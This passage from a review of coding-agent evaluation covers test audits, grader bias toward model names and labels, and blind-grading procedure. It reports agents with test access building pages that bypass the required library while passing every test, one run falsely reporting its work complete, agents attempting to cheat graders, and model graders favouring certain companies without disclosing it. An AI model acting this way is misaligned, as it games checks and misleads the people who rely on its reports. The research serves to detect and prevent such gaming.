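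The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refutations. On the other four benchmarks together, TestJack refuted 18.6% of the passing submissions.

DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon wrote their own tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones, yet they have the highest rates, though SWE-Marathon's figure covers only two tasks. Task size may explain much of this. Suppose a task has 11 requirements that no test checks, and a submission has an independent 5% chance of breaking each one. Then about 43% of submissions will break at least one (1 − 0.95¹¹), even if the rest of the suite is excellent.

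TestJack examines only submissions that passed, so it can lower a success rate but never raise it. SWE-Bench Pro also has many tests that reject correct work, so the lower rates aren't estimates of the true ones. Yao and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the audit. An agent that searches a large submission for any broken requirement has many chances to flag something the specification doesn't require, and the reviewer agent has to catch every such mistake.

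Estimates for the same benchmark also vary widely. On SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues' tests rejected about 1% of passing submissions, while *SWE-ABS* rejected 20%. TestJack refuted 7.6% of a newer set of passing submissions from a single model. These differences reflect the submissions as well as the methods, so they don't show which method is most accurate.

### A cheaper audit with different verdicts

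The full audit costs about $9 per submission on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, based on the costs that Yao and colleagues report. To reduce this, they tried a cheaper version on those three benchmarks, in which submissions to the same task share tests.

The cheaper version starts by comparing the task description with the hidden tests and writing tests for whatever the hidden tests miss, without looking at any submission. It then picks a passing submission at random, audits it in full, and runs any witness tests it finds on all the others. It does this up to three times per task.

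In one task, agents had to add a new cookie store to httpx, a Python library for web requests. Forty-two submissions passed the hidden tests, but 11 of them failed the tests written in advance. Nine of the 11 crashed when a program passed the store to a single request, although the task description says the store must work wherever the library accepts cookies. Three audits then led to four more tests, which another 13 submissions failed. One of the audited submissions sent secure cookies over an encrypted WebSocket connection, although the description allows them only over HTTPS.

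Across the three benchmarks, the cheaper version cost 85% less and found 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had refuted. But it refuted 1,863 submissions in total, compared with the full audit's 1,265, and the full audit agreed with only 49.2% of those verdicts. The published percentages for DeepSWE imply roughly the following split:

| | Cheap version refutes | Cheap version accepts | Total |
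|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit refutes | 902 | 338 | 1,240 |
| Full audit accepts | 920 | 688 | 1,608 |
| Total | 1,822 | 1,026 | 2,848 |

The two versions agree on 56% of the submissions, when chance would give 48%, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.15. The verdict on a single DeepSWE submission therefore depends a great deal on which version produced it. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. In the full audit, a test based on a doubtful reading of the description affects one submission, while the version with shared tests applies it to every submission for the task. The full audit probably also misses some real faults that the shared tests catch.

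Yao and colleagues also ran the *SWE-ABS* method on these benchmarks. Its tests found 9.9% of the submissions that TestJack's full audit had refuted, and the tests that the cheaper version writes in advance found 13.4% on their own. This suggests that many faults depend on how a particular agent wrote its code and are hard to foresee. But using TestJack's own audit as the standard favours methods that resemble it.

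### The dispute over DeepSWE

Datacurve designed DeepSWE to have better tests than its predecessors. According to Epoch AI, the 113 tasks are original, and hand-written programs check the observable behaviour of submissions without requiring a particular implementation. VentureBeat reports that, in Datacurve's own audit, the tests accepted wrong submissions 0.3% of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1% of the time. TestJack, however, refuted 43.5% of the submissions that passed.

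The different denominators of these percentages explain little of the gap between them. VentureBeat's wording does not make clear whether the 0.3% is a share of wrong submissions or of all trials. TestJack's refutations are 20% of all 6,236 DeepSWE trials, and 27% of the wrong submissions if every submission that failed the hidden tests was also wrong. The two audits differ by a factor of more than 60 on either reading.

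Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two audits, even though Datacurve looked at only 30 randomly chosen tasks. If the trials were spread evenly, each task had about 55, so the 1,240 refuted submissions must have come from at least 23 tasks. The chance that a random draw of 30 would miss all 23 is about 1 in 3,000. Changes to the benchmark don't explain the gap either, since both audits used the first version. Datacurve's June revision, described in *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), removed unreliable tests but left the pass rates and the order of the models much the same.

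A more promising explanation is that Datacurve relied on a model's judgement of each patch, while TestJack ran tests. Some faults are easy to miss when reading a patch. For example, one httpx submission dropped the "secure" mark when it imported cookies from another collection, and the mistake shows only when a program imports a secure cookie and then makes an unencrypted request. VentureBeat doesn't report whether Datacurve's model could run code.

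This is probably not the whole explanation, because it would predict a similar gap on SWE-Bench Pro, and the gap there is much smaller. Datacurve's method gave 8.5% on that benchmark, while TestJack refuted 15% of all trials, or 24% of the wrong ones, so the two audits differ only by a factor of about two or three. Different models wrote the submissions in each audit, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change in the gap.

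The tasks also differ. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, and its task descriptions are less than half as long. Larger patches are harder to judge by reading, so Datacurve's model may have missed faults. Shorter descriptions leave more requirements implied, so TestJack may have enforced doubtful ones.

TestJack's blame rule found ambiguous requirements in 29 of the 113 tasks. Yao and colleagues report this only for tests from the cheaper version, so it is unclear how far the rule affected the 43.5%. But ambiguity in those tasks probably can't explain the whole 43.5%. If passing submissions were spread evenly across tasks, about 730 of them came from those 29 tasks. Even if TestJack had refuted all 730 by mistake, about 500 refutations would remain, or 18% of passing submissions.

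The 0.3% figure seems too low. At that rate, the 6,236 trials would include fewer than 20 wrong submissions that passed, but the httpx task alone had 11 that broke requirements stated outright in its description. The 43.5% figure is also doubtful because the two versions of TestJack agree so little. People could narrow the range by checking a random sample of the refutations against the task descriptions, without knowing which model wrote the code.

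### What happens when agents can run the tests

Hidden tests lose some of their value if agents can see the results while they work. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this in *Building to the Test*, using a single large task. They gave agents a working data table written for React, a framework for building web pages, and asked them to build a reusable library that behaves the same way in Angular, a rival framework. They graded the result with 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. The tests can't run on a library alone, so they run on a small demonstration page that is supposed to use it.

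The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.5. Each worked under three conditions, three times per condition:

- It had no access to the tests.
- It could run the tests, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- It could run the tests, but the instructions left out that warning and some of the other guidance.

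Agents with access saw only the tests' names and whether each one passed, not their code. Ma and colleagues also checked whether the demonstration page really used the library for four features: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs in which the page bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
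| No access | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Access without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without access, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. With access, nearly every run scored almost perfectly, but in seven of the 12 runs the demonstration page contained its own copy of at least one feature, and the library's version was either unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library, and still reported that the work was complete.

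To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's resizing code in two runs that had passed all 29 resizing tests. All 29 still passed in the GPT-5.5 run, because the page never used that code, but 12 failed in the Claude run.

The only low score with access to the tests, 161, came from a GPT-5.5 run that never used them, and its library was genuine. Access didn't always do harm. In four of its six runs with access, Claude passed every test with a library that the page really used. But none of the six runs included the unit tests and packaging file that Claude wrote in every run without access.

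The effect of the warning is uncertain because this is one task with few runs, and the two sets of instructions differed in several ways. The task asked for a reusable library, but the tests accepted any page that behaved correctly. For the runs without access, Ma and colleagues wrote their own page around each library. If they had graded every run that way, an agent could not have passed by putting the features in its own page instead of in the library.

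### Fair comparisons with adaptive tests

An advantage of adaptive suites like TestJack's is that an agent can't shape its code to tests that haven't been written yet. But adaptive tests, unlike fixed ones, may not treat every submission alike. Suppose two policies, A and B, each have 100 passing submissions, of which 30 are wrong. If adaptive tests catch 80% of A's wrong submissions and 50% of B's, A loses 24 passes and B loses 15. B then appears better by nine submissions, although the two are equally good.

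A difference like this could arise because one policy writes code that is easier to inspect, or because the auditor expects less of that policy. TestJack's audit agent may have access to the name of the model it is examining, since the files it receives can include the name and its report has a field for it.

Running the same tests on every submission removes much of this problem. An evaluator can audit an equal number of submissions from each policy, have a reviewer check each new test against the specification, and then run the accepted tests on all the submissions. Faults that occur in only one policy's submissions can still go undetected if the audits miss them, so the random sample should be large enough to include each policy's typical faults.

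## What graders do when they know who wrote the work

To find out whether knowing the author changes a grader's verdict, researchers keep the work the same and vary only the label on it.

### One model's answers under four names

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test with coding agents as the graders, and called it Agentic Grading. They took everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, such as one for a simile using the words "cat" and "cloud", and had a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer each request four times. They put ten requests and their answers in a spreadsheet, with a column naming the supposed author of each answer: `claude-opus-3`, `claude-haiku-3.5`, `gpt-4o` or `gpt-4o-mini`.

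All four names were false. Betley and colleagues assigned them at random for each request and shuffled the order of the answers. The grader had to open the file, pick the best answer to each request and save its choices. In a second version, Claude Haiku 4.5 again wrote the answers, which were proofs of statements from undergraduate mathematics.

The three graders were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Qwen Agent running Qwen3.6-Max. Each graded 250 files, or 2,500 questions, in each version. Every answer was equally likely to carry any of the four names, so over many questions an unbiased grader would choose each name about 25% of the time, even if some answers were better than others.

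All three graders favoured the names of the two larger models, Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o. On the proofs, for example, Claude Code chose `claude-opus-3` in 37% of cases and `gpt-4o` in 26%. It chose the two smaller models in the remaining 37%, whereas an unbiased grader would have chosen them in 50%.

Claude Code and Codex also tended to favour their own company. The table shows which name each of them chose more often when comparing models of similar size:

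| Grader | Chat, larger models | Chat, smaller models | Proofs, larger models | Proofs, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 3 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 3 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Codex | GPT-4o | tied | tied | GPT-4o mini |

The graders might believe that their own company's models are better. To check this, Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how well they expected each of the four models to do. For the chat requests, Claude Opus 4.7 rated GPT-4o higher than Claude Opus 3 but had chosen Claude Opus 3's name more often. GPT-5.4 rated Claude Opus 3 slightly higher but had chosen GPT-4o more often. Beliefs about ability therefore don't seem to explain the whole preference. However, the graders gave these ratings with their reasoning switched off, so the ratings may differ from what they thought while working.

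The evidence for company loyalty is stronger for Claude Opus 4.7 than for GPT-5.4, which favoured OpenAI only in the grading task. Claude also favoured Anthropic in other tests. For instance, it gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic. Qwen Agent had no answers from its own company to choose, yet it favoured Anthropic's names in both versions, so a grader can prefer a company's name without being loyal to that company.

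When the labels are true, a grader has some reason to favour a stronger model's name, because that model's answer is more likely to be good. But the evaluator runs the comparison to find out which policy is better, and a grader that relies on reputation partly repeats its prior assumptions. A new model with no reputation would be at a disadvantage however good its code was.

### "Your own" and "another model"

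Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the effect of reputation by not naming any model. They also removed writing style, which might let a grader recognise its own work, by having models select story elements instead of writing stories. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence elements, such as events and characters, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then graded the selections on 7-point scales for qualities such as originality and coherence.

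The graders first scored the selections blind. Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than the others', but mostly because some models had made better selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other grader also ranked them among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each grader, and left out two graders that gave nearly everything the same few scores. After these changes, graders favored their own work by an average of 0.003 points.

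Next, they paired selections that a grader had scored about equally when blind, one of its own and one by another model. They showed each selection to the grader under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The average scores were:

| | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Actually one of the two sources | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Actually the other source | 4.91 | 4.48 |

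The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten graders gave selections higher scores when they were labeled "own". Compared with the blind scores, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them, so hiding only one label would not have solved the problem.

Real names can have larger effects. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model was grading. When texts carried false names, the rate at which a grader preferred a text changed by up to 50 percentage points, but its ratings of specific qualities changed by no more than 12. Graders may therefore be harder to sway when they score specific qualities than when they only pick a favourite.

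### No sign of it in the explanations

An evaluator may not be able to detect this bias by reading the grader's comments. Betley and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check everything the three graders wrote for the user in 1,500 runs. It found no admission that the names had influenced a choice, no use of a name as a reason, and no mention that the names might cause bias.

In one run, Claude Code's closing message listed the four names when describing the file's contents. A user would learn from it that the grader had seen the names, but not that they had affected its choices. Betley and colleagues did not check the graders' private reasoning or tool calls, which might have shown more. Still, a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence that a grader ignored the names, and swapping them and grading again is a much better test.

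### Two requests for fairness

Betley and colleagues also tried telling Claude Code and Codex to be fair, using the chat requests. The soft instruction was to use only the columns "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment", and the strict one was to load only the question and answer columns.

| Grader | No fairness instruction | Soft instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | biased | unbiased | unbiased |
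| Codex | biased | biased | unbiased |

The soft instruction leaves the grader to work out that using the column of names is inappropriate. The strict instruction doesn't depend on the grader's idea of fairness, because a grader that follows it never loads the names.

Neither instruction asks a grader to look at the names and then ignore them. Betley and colleagues cite studies in which information biased models even after they were told to ignore it. *Prestige over merit* (2025), on language models as reviewers of scientific papers, describes fairness instructions as brittle. It also cites an audit of nine models in which some biases barely showed in the models' scores but did show in the probabilities they assigned to each possible score. A grader may therefore look fair on a coarse scale and still favour one author in close cases.

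An evaluator who controls the file can delete the column, which has the same effect as the strict instruction and doesn't rely on the grader to obey.

### How far this applies to code

Agentic Grading used chat replies and proofs, so its results don't show how large the bias would be for code. A name probably also had more effect than it would in ordinary grading, because the grader had to choose one of four answers that came from the same model and were often about equally good. A name can easily break a tie, but it would probably matter less if one patch worked and another crashed. Deciding whether a single patch is correct is also a different task from picking the best of four answers.

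Still, an evaluator most needs a reliable grader when the comparison is close. When Claude Code chose one of the two larger models' names on the proofs, it chose Anthropic's 59% of the time (37 out of 63). If it had the same preference between equally good patches, a policy labelled as Anthropic's would win 59 out of 100 comparisons against one labelled as OpenAI's. The bias also appeared on the proofs, which are closer to code than the chat replies are because a careful reader can check a proof for errors.

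In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues asked eight models to judge whether functions contained security flaws. They added statements about who had written the code, how to approach the task, or what an earlier analysis had concluded. All eight models were susceptible to such cues. The researchers concluded that the cues mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code, and had less effect on how well it told safe code from unsafe code.

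A change in willingness is enough to spoil a comparison. Suppose two policies each submit 60 correct and 40 wrong patches, and the grader is lenient towards a respected name and strict towards an unfamiliar one:

| | Respected name | Unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches passed, of 60 | 54 | 45 |
| Wrong patches passed, of 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Total passed | 64 | 49 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 84 | 81 |

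The policies are equally good, but their scores differ by 15 points. An evaluator who checked only the share of correct verdicts would find 84% for one and 81% for the other, and might conclude the grader treated them alike.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested twelve cues in the instructions given to models that grade code, including visible model names. Several cues shifted the verdicts on unchanged code, in some settings by enough to alter the ranking of the models being compared. The cues they highlight for large effects are mostly of other kinds, such as appeals to authority, so the results are better evidence for caution about labels in general than for how much a model's name matters.

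### Engineers reviewing the same code

The evidence on people comes from code review and is more mixed. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece came with an invented author, either a Level 1 engineer or a much more senior Principal engineer. The commit message said either that AI had helped generate the code or that it had not.

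Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, each randomly paired with a different combination of author seniority and AI use. They rated the code's quality, readability and security, and its author's competence. In total, they completed 1,788 reviews.

The sentence about AI had no detectable effect. It changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06). Seniority had a small effect. Reviewers rated the same code 0.15 standard deviations higher, and its author's competence 0.18 higher, when the author had a Principal engineer's title rather than a junior one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a shift of 0.15 means that a random review under the senior title gives a higher score than a random review under the junior one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the title had no effect.

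The title affected the engineers' ratings but not how many comments they left or whether they would recommend hiring the author. A grader asked for an overall score might be biased in the same way and still find the same number of faults.

Butler and colleagues did not check directly whether each engineer had noticed the sentence about AI. Some clearly had, because 28 of 238 written comments on code with the AI disclosure mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on code without it. If many others missed it, the experiment would understate the sentence's effect on those who read it.

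### Patches chosen again after a false reveal

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, did find a reaction against AI. Their participants examined four real security flaws in Java programs. For each flaw, they chose between two patches that both passed the relevant tests, without knowing who had written them. The researchers then told them that a human developer had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them change their choice. In fact, language models had written both, one by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

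In half of the cases, the researchers attributed the patch the participant had chosen to a human, and in the other half to a language model. After excluding people who failed attention checks or did not consent to the use of their data, they had 372 choices by 79 master's students and 14 professionals. The table shows how often people abandoned their first choice:

| Participants | Chosen patch attributed to a human | Chosen patch attributed to a language model |
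|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| All | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The students were three times as likely to abandon a patch when they believed a language model had written it. The professionals showed no difference, but there were too few of them to rule out a similar effect. With 28 choices in each group, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, as large as the difference among the students.

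The design could exaggerate the effect or hide part of it. Telling graders where a patch came from and immediately inviting them to choose again suggests that the source should matter. But they had already committed to a choice and explained it in writing, so a label they saw before reading the patches might have influenced them more.

### The experiment with 385 developers

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 developers to review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. They varied the revision's label (human or AI), its correctness, and the complexity of the code. The label had no statistically supported effect. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but there was no clear evidence that this depended on the label.

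This null result doesn't rule out a moderate bias. If each label went to about half the developers, and about half of each group accepted the revision, the margin of error for the difference would be around ten points. That is close to the 10.8-point difference Iannone and colleagues found across all their participants.

### Why the results differ

Familiarity with AI may explain part of the disagreement. Butler and colleagues describe a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code, so a similar penalty might have been too rare to detect.

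The labels also described authorship differently. Butler and colleagues presented the author as a human who had used AI as a tool and was still responsible for the code, while Iannone and colleagues attributed the whole patch to a language model. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, with 37 students, reviewers accepted fewer changes when the changes were labeled as written by a machine. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that this association was small and that the supposed author was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models.

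The task probably also matters. Iannone and colleagues asked people to choose between two patches that both passed the tests, so little besides the label often distinguished them. Singh and colleagues asked for a decision about a revision that was either correct or incorrect. As with the model graders, a label can influence a choice more when the pieces of work are similar.

Professional experience doesn't protect reviewers from every kind of label. In Iannone and colleagues' study, an AI label seemed to affect professionals less than students. But the Microsoft engineers rated juniors' code lower, whereas an earlier study of students by Yabesi and colleagues found that an author's seniority did not affect ratings of code quality. Butler and colleagues suggest that people who work in a hierarchy learn to treat rank as a sign of expertise.

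None of these experiments told people which of several AI models had written the code. A general distrust of AI would affect every coding agent's submissions, so it would distort a comparison mainly if some of the submissions were by humans. The seniority result is the closest parallel to comparing a famous model with an unknown one, because a model's name, like a seniority label, suggests how skilled the author is. A model's reputation seems likely to have a similar effect on human reviewers.

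Surveys can't settle how much knowing the author affects graders, because people may not know what influences them. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones. If they still had doubts about a change, 43.9% said they would block it when AI had written it, compared with 19.4% when a human had. These answers suggest a much stronger reaction than the experiments at Microsoft or with the 385 developers found. People can also underreport an influence. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the authors' profile pictures during code review, but only 2% said they had.

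### Blinded and unblinded doctors

Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias by having blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, neurologists who knew which treatment each patient had received saw an apparent benefit in one group that blinded neurologists did not see (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, *The Impact of Blinding on the Results of a Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Multiple Sclerosis Clinical Trial*, 1994).

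*Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. Most of the outcomes required subjective judgement, such as whether a patient's condition had improved. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36%, measured as an odds ratio (the odds of an outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it). The size of the bias varied greatly between trials.

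The two kinds of assessor nevertheless agreed about most patients, and the bias came from disagreements about a few. The same can happen with code. Suppose an unblinded grader gives the same verdict as a blinded one on 95 of a policy's 100 submissions, but passes the other five, which the blinded grader fails. The two graders agree 95% of the time, yet knowing who wrote the code has raised the policy's score by five points.

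## How to run a blind grading

Suppose an evaluator compares policies A and B on 25 tasks, with one trial of each policy per task, and asks graders to read the 50 submissions. A coordinator who does no grading prepares the material and keeps the key, a file that links each submission to its policy. The work goes in this order:

1. Freeze each submission when the agent stops.
2. Make a copy for the graders and remove whatever identifies the policy.
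3. Give each copy a random label.
4. Shuffle the order.
5. Put the key where the graders can't reach it.
6. Run the tests and collect the graders' verdicts.
7. Decide which submissions to exclude.
8. Open the key and compute the scores.

The key comes last because anyone who knows the scores by policy may let them influence whatever is still undecided.

### Freezing the submissions

Without a frozen copy, a submission can change after the agent has finished. A process the agent started may keep editing files, or a colleague may repair one policy's patch when it fails to apply but not do the same for the other policy.

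*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organising a coding agent. Once an agent could no longer write to the repository, a separate process saved the complete diff from the starting commit and made it unchangeable. The process left out the control software's files, which would have revealed the set-up to anyone reading the patch.

Freezing a submission carelessly can lose part of the agent's work. Git's ordinary `diff` command omits new files that the agent never added to version control, so a correct submission may arrive without its main module. Some harnesses commit their changes, and comparing their final files with the latest commit would then show an empty patch. The coordinator should compare against the recorded starting commit instead and include new files. The coordinator should also store a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) so that anyone can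 later confirm that the graded version is the frozen one.

### Removing what identifies the policy

Only graders who read the code need a cleaned copy. The tests should run on the frozen original, so a mistake in cleaning can't change a test result.

| What to remove | What it can reveal | What removal can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Commit messages and trailers (lines that a tool adds at the end) | The agent's name, as in "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | The reason for an unusual change |
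| Author names, branch names, dates and folder paths | The account or machine the agent used | Little that a grader needs |
| Configuration files and logs | The harness that created them | A file that the task asked for |
| The agent's closing message | The agent's name and way of writing | Warnings, or steps the user must take |
| Names in comments and text strings | The model or its maker | Ordinary words and working code |

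The last row needs the most care. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) used a filter to delete agents' names from the text of pull requests. One of the agents is called Cursor, so the filter also deleted the word "cursor" where it meant a pointer into a database. In a patch, the same filter would break a line such as `cursor.execute(query)`.

Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021) had a similar problem when they hid authors' names during real code reviews at Google for *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*. One developer had added their own name to the list of people who may approve changes to some code. The reviewer saw only that "redacted" was joining the list, and had to reveal the name to judge the change. A second person who isn't grading should compare each cleaned copy with the original, and the coordinator should run the tests on both and check that the results match.

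Deleting names from commit messages and closing messages is not enough to hide which agent wrote them. Ghaleb trained a classifier to identify the agent, using 33,580 pull requests by five agents. After trailers and tool links were removed, the agent's name still appeared in the prose of 20% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests and 19% of Devin's. Using only descriptions and commit messages, the classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.97 with every name and link in place and 0.95 with all of them removed. It could still recognize the agents by their habits. For example, 97% of Copilot's pull requests began with a commit called "Initial plan", and OpenAI's Codex was brief in everything it wrote.

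Claude Code was an exception, since its score fell from 0.72 to 0.45. The higher figure was partly circular, because the dataset's makers had identified Claude Code's pull requests by the same trailer that Ghaleb removed.

It is therefore safer to withhold these messages completely, although graders then lose the agent's explanation, which a real reviewer would have. An evaluator who wants to grade the explanations can show them in a second round, once the grades for the code are final.

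### Labels, order and the key

Each submission needs its own random label, so that a slip reveals the source of only one submission. If all of policy A's work carries the label "Agent 1", a single slip reveals the source of all 25 submissions. Even without a slip, the graders may form an opinion of Agent 1 that affects later grades.

The order can also reveal the source. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed models two programs, named the two authors, and asked which program a given author had written. An early version of the prompt listed the names in the same order as the programs, and most of the models scored 86–99% from that alone. After the researchers randomised the order of the names separately, no model scored above 82%.

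Shuffling also prevents a grader from scoring all of one policy's submissions while fresh and attentive, or all of them while tired and severe. But if the submissions are shuffled completely, a grader may see the same task twice, hours apart, and have to learn it again. To avoid this, the coordinator can keep the two submissions for each task together, toss a coin to decide which comes first, and shuffle the order of the tasks.

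A model grader may open any file it can access, so it should work in a new folder that contains only the cleaned copies, with nothing revealing in the file names. Human graders should work separately and not search the web for the patch, since the agent's original pull request may be public.

Graders sometimes need a fact that the blinding hides. The Google reviewers had a button that revealed the author, and they pressed it in 47 of about 5,200 reviews, often because they needed more context. In a comparison of agents, a grader can ask the coordinator, who should give the same information about both submissions and record it.

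### Checking the test run

Before testing any submission, the evaluator should confirm in the grading environment that the reference solution still passes the hidden tests and that the unmodified code still fails them. Repeating both runs exposes tests whose results vary by chance.

Errors can still occur during grading after these checks pass. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) required all of them before comparing harnesses on a private set of tasks, and they exposed one defective reference solution. The first full grading still produced 85 errors because a disk had filled up. Arjmandi deleted and regraded 114 suspect results, and the errors disappeared. If an evaluator tested all of A's submissions and then all of B's, a disk that filled up during B's tests would harm only B's results. The test runs should therefore follow a shuffled order too.

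The evaluator also has to set what the tests can reach on the network. With open access, packages that the tests download may change between runs. Without access, the evaluator must supply the packages in advance, and the obvious choice is those the reference solution uses.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, found that testing patches with the network off and only the reference solution's packages available can fail good work. They picked 11 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro in which the reference solution changes the version of a package. Under these conditions, 6 of 15 patches that had passed the official tests failed every time. All six passed once the researchers supplied the packages those patches used.

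They selected these tasks because problems were likely, so 6 in 15 is not a typical rate. In a broader sample, they switched off the network without adding any packages, and there were no failures among the 59 accepted patches that this could have affected. It is safest to store each submission's own packages before testing, but to leave out later releases of the project itself, which may contain the fix.

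Ding and colleagues also repeated 1,929 test runs from an earlier experiment on self-improving agents. Rebuilding the software environment changed 16 of the verdicts (0.8%), even though each verdict was the majority of three runs. That didn't change which agent came first, but it could create a gap between two policies that perform almost equally well. Every submission for a task should run on the same kind of machine, in the same version of the environment.

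Finally, the submitted code must not have access to the expected values. Many test suites run the code in the same environment that holds the answers and reports the result, so code that interferes with that environment can pass without being correct. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) describes SplitBench, a system that separates running the code from judging it. In one task, the agent extends a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` gives `"ace"`. The test environment receives the expression without the answer, runs it and returns the output. A trusted program outside that environment then compares the output with `"ace"`.

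Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two benchmarks to this form, and the new grading agreed with the old on 98.7% of attempts. Most of the other tasks needed something the system can't handle, such as a service that keeps running. When the researchers had agents try to cheat on the converted tasks, none got past the separation. About a quarter of these attempts still passed, mostly because the original tests were weak, which separation can't fix.

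### Exclusions before the key

Some trials will fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, and someone has to decide which of them to exclude. A person who knows the scores can change the result through these decisions without meaning to. Suppose agent A passes 15 of 25 tasks and agent B passes 14, a gap of 4 percentage points. If the evaluator checks only A's failures, finds two that seem to have been caused by the machine and drops them, A's rate becomes 15 of 23 and the gap grows to 9 points, even though B may have had two such failures as well.

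The evaluator should write down the rules before the first trial and apply them before opening the key. Zhao, Liu and colleagues counted an equipment failure as neither a success nor a failure, and they allowed no selective reruns. Two of their 60 trials ended without a result under this rule, one after the agent was exposed to an earlier solution and the other after exposure to private material.

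The researchers had planned 140 trials but cut the number to 60 after seeing interim results. Although they had chosen the remaining 20 tasks earlier and without regard to the results, they accepted that the study could no longer confirm anything and called it exploratory.

Trials that run out of time need a grading rule as well. Arjmandi stopped each agent after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch it had, although a document written before the experiment specified that timeouts would count as failures. Of the 81 trials that ran out of time, 22 had already produced a passing patch. Either rule is defensible, but the choice affects a slow policy more than a fast one, so nobody should set the rule after seeing which policy benefits.

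Evaluators can also exclude too many trials. If a submission uses so much memory that the tests crash, the submission is probably at fault, and dropping it would hide a real defect. SplitBench counts crashes inside the test environment against the submission and excludes only failures of the surrounding system. When the evaluator excludes a trial, dropping that task for both policies is usually fairest.

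### How much the style gives away

The cleaned code still has a style, and a trained classifier can use it to identify the model. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had written a C program. It was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

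The conditions favoured the classifier. It learned from thousands of labelled programs by each model, and it only had to choose among those five models. The programs were complete answers to short exercises generated from 300 templates, so the classifier had probably seen each model solve very similar problems. The programs also contained comments, and removing them lowered the accuracy of another classifier in the study from 92.7% to 85.5%.

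*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) made the problem harder by using five models all from OpenAI, and still reached 95.8% accuracy. With 20 models from various companies, accuracy was about 86–88%. A five-model classifier's accuracy fell by only one or two points on 500 programs for entirely new tasks, so it hadn't merely memorised the exercises.

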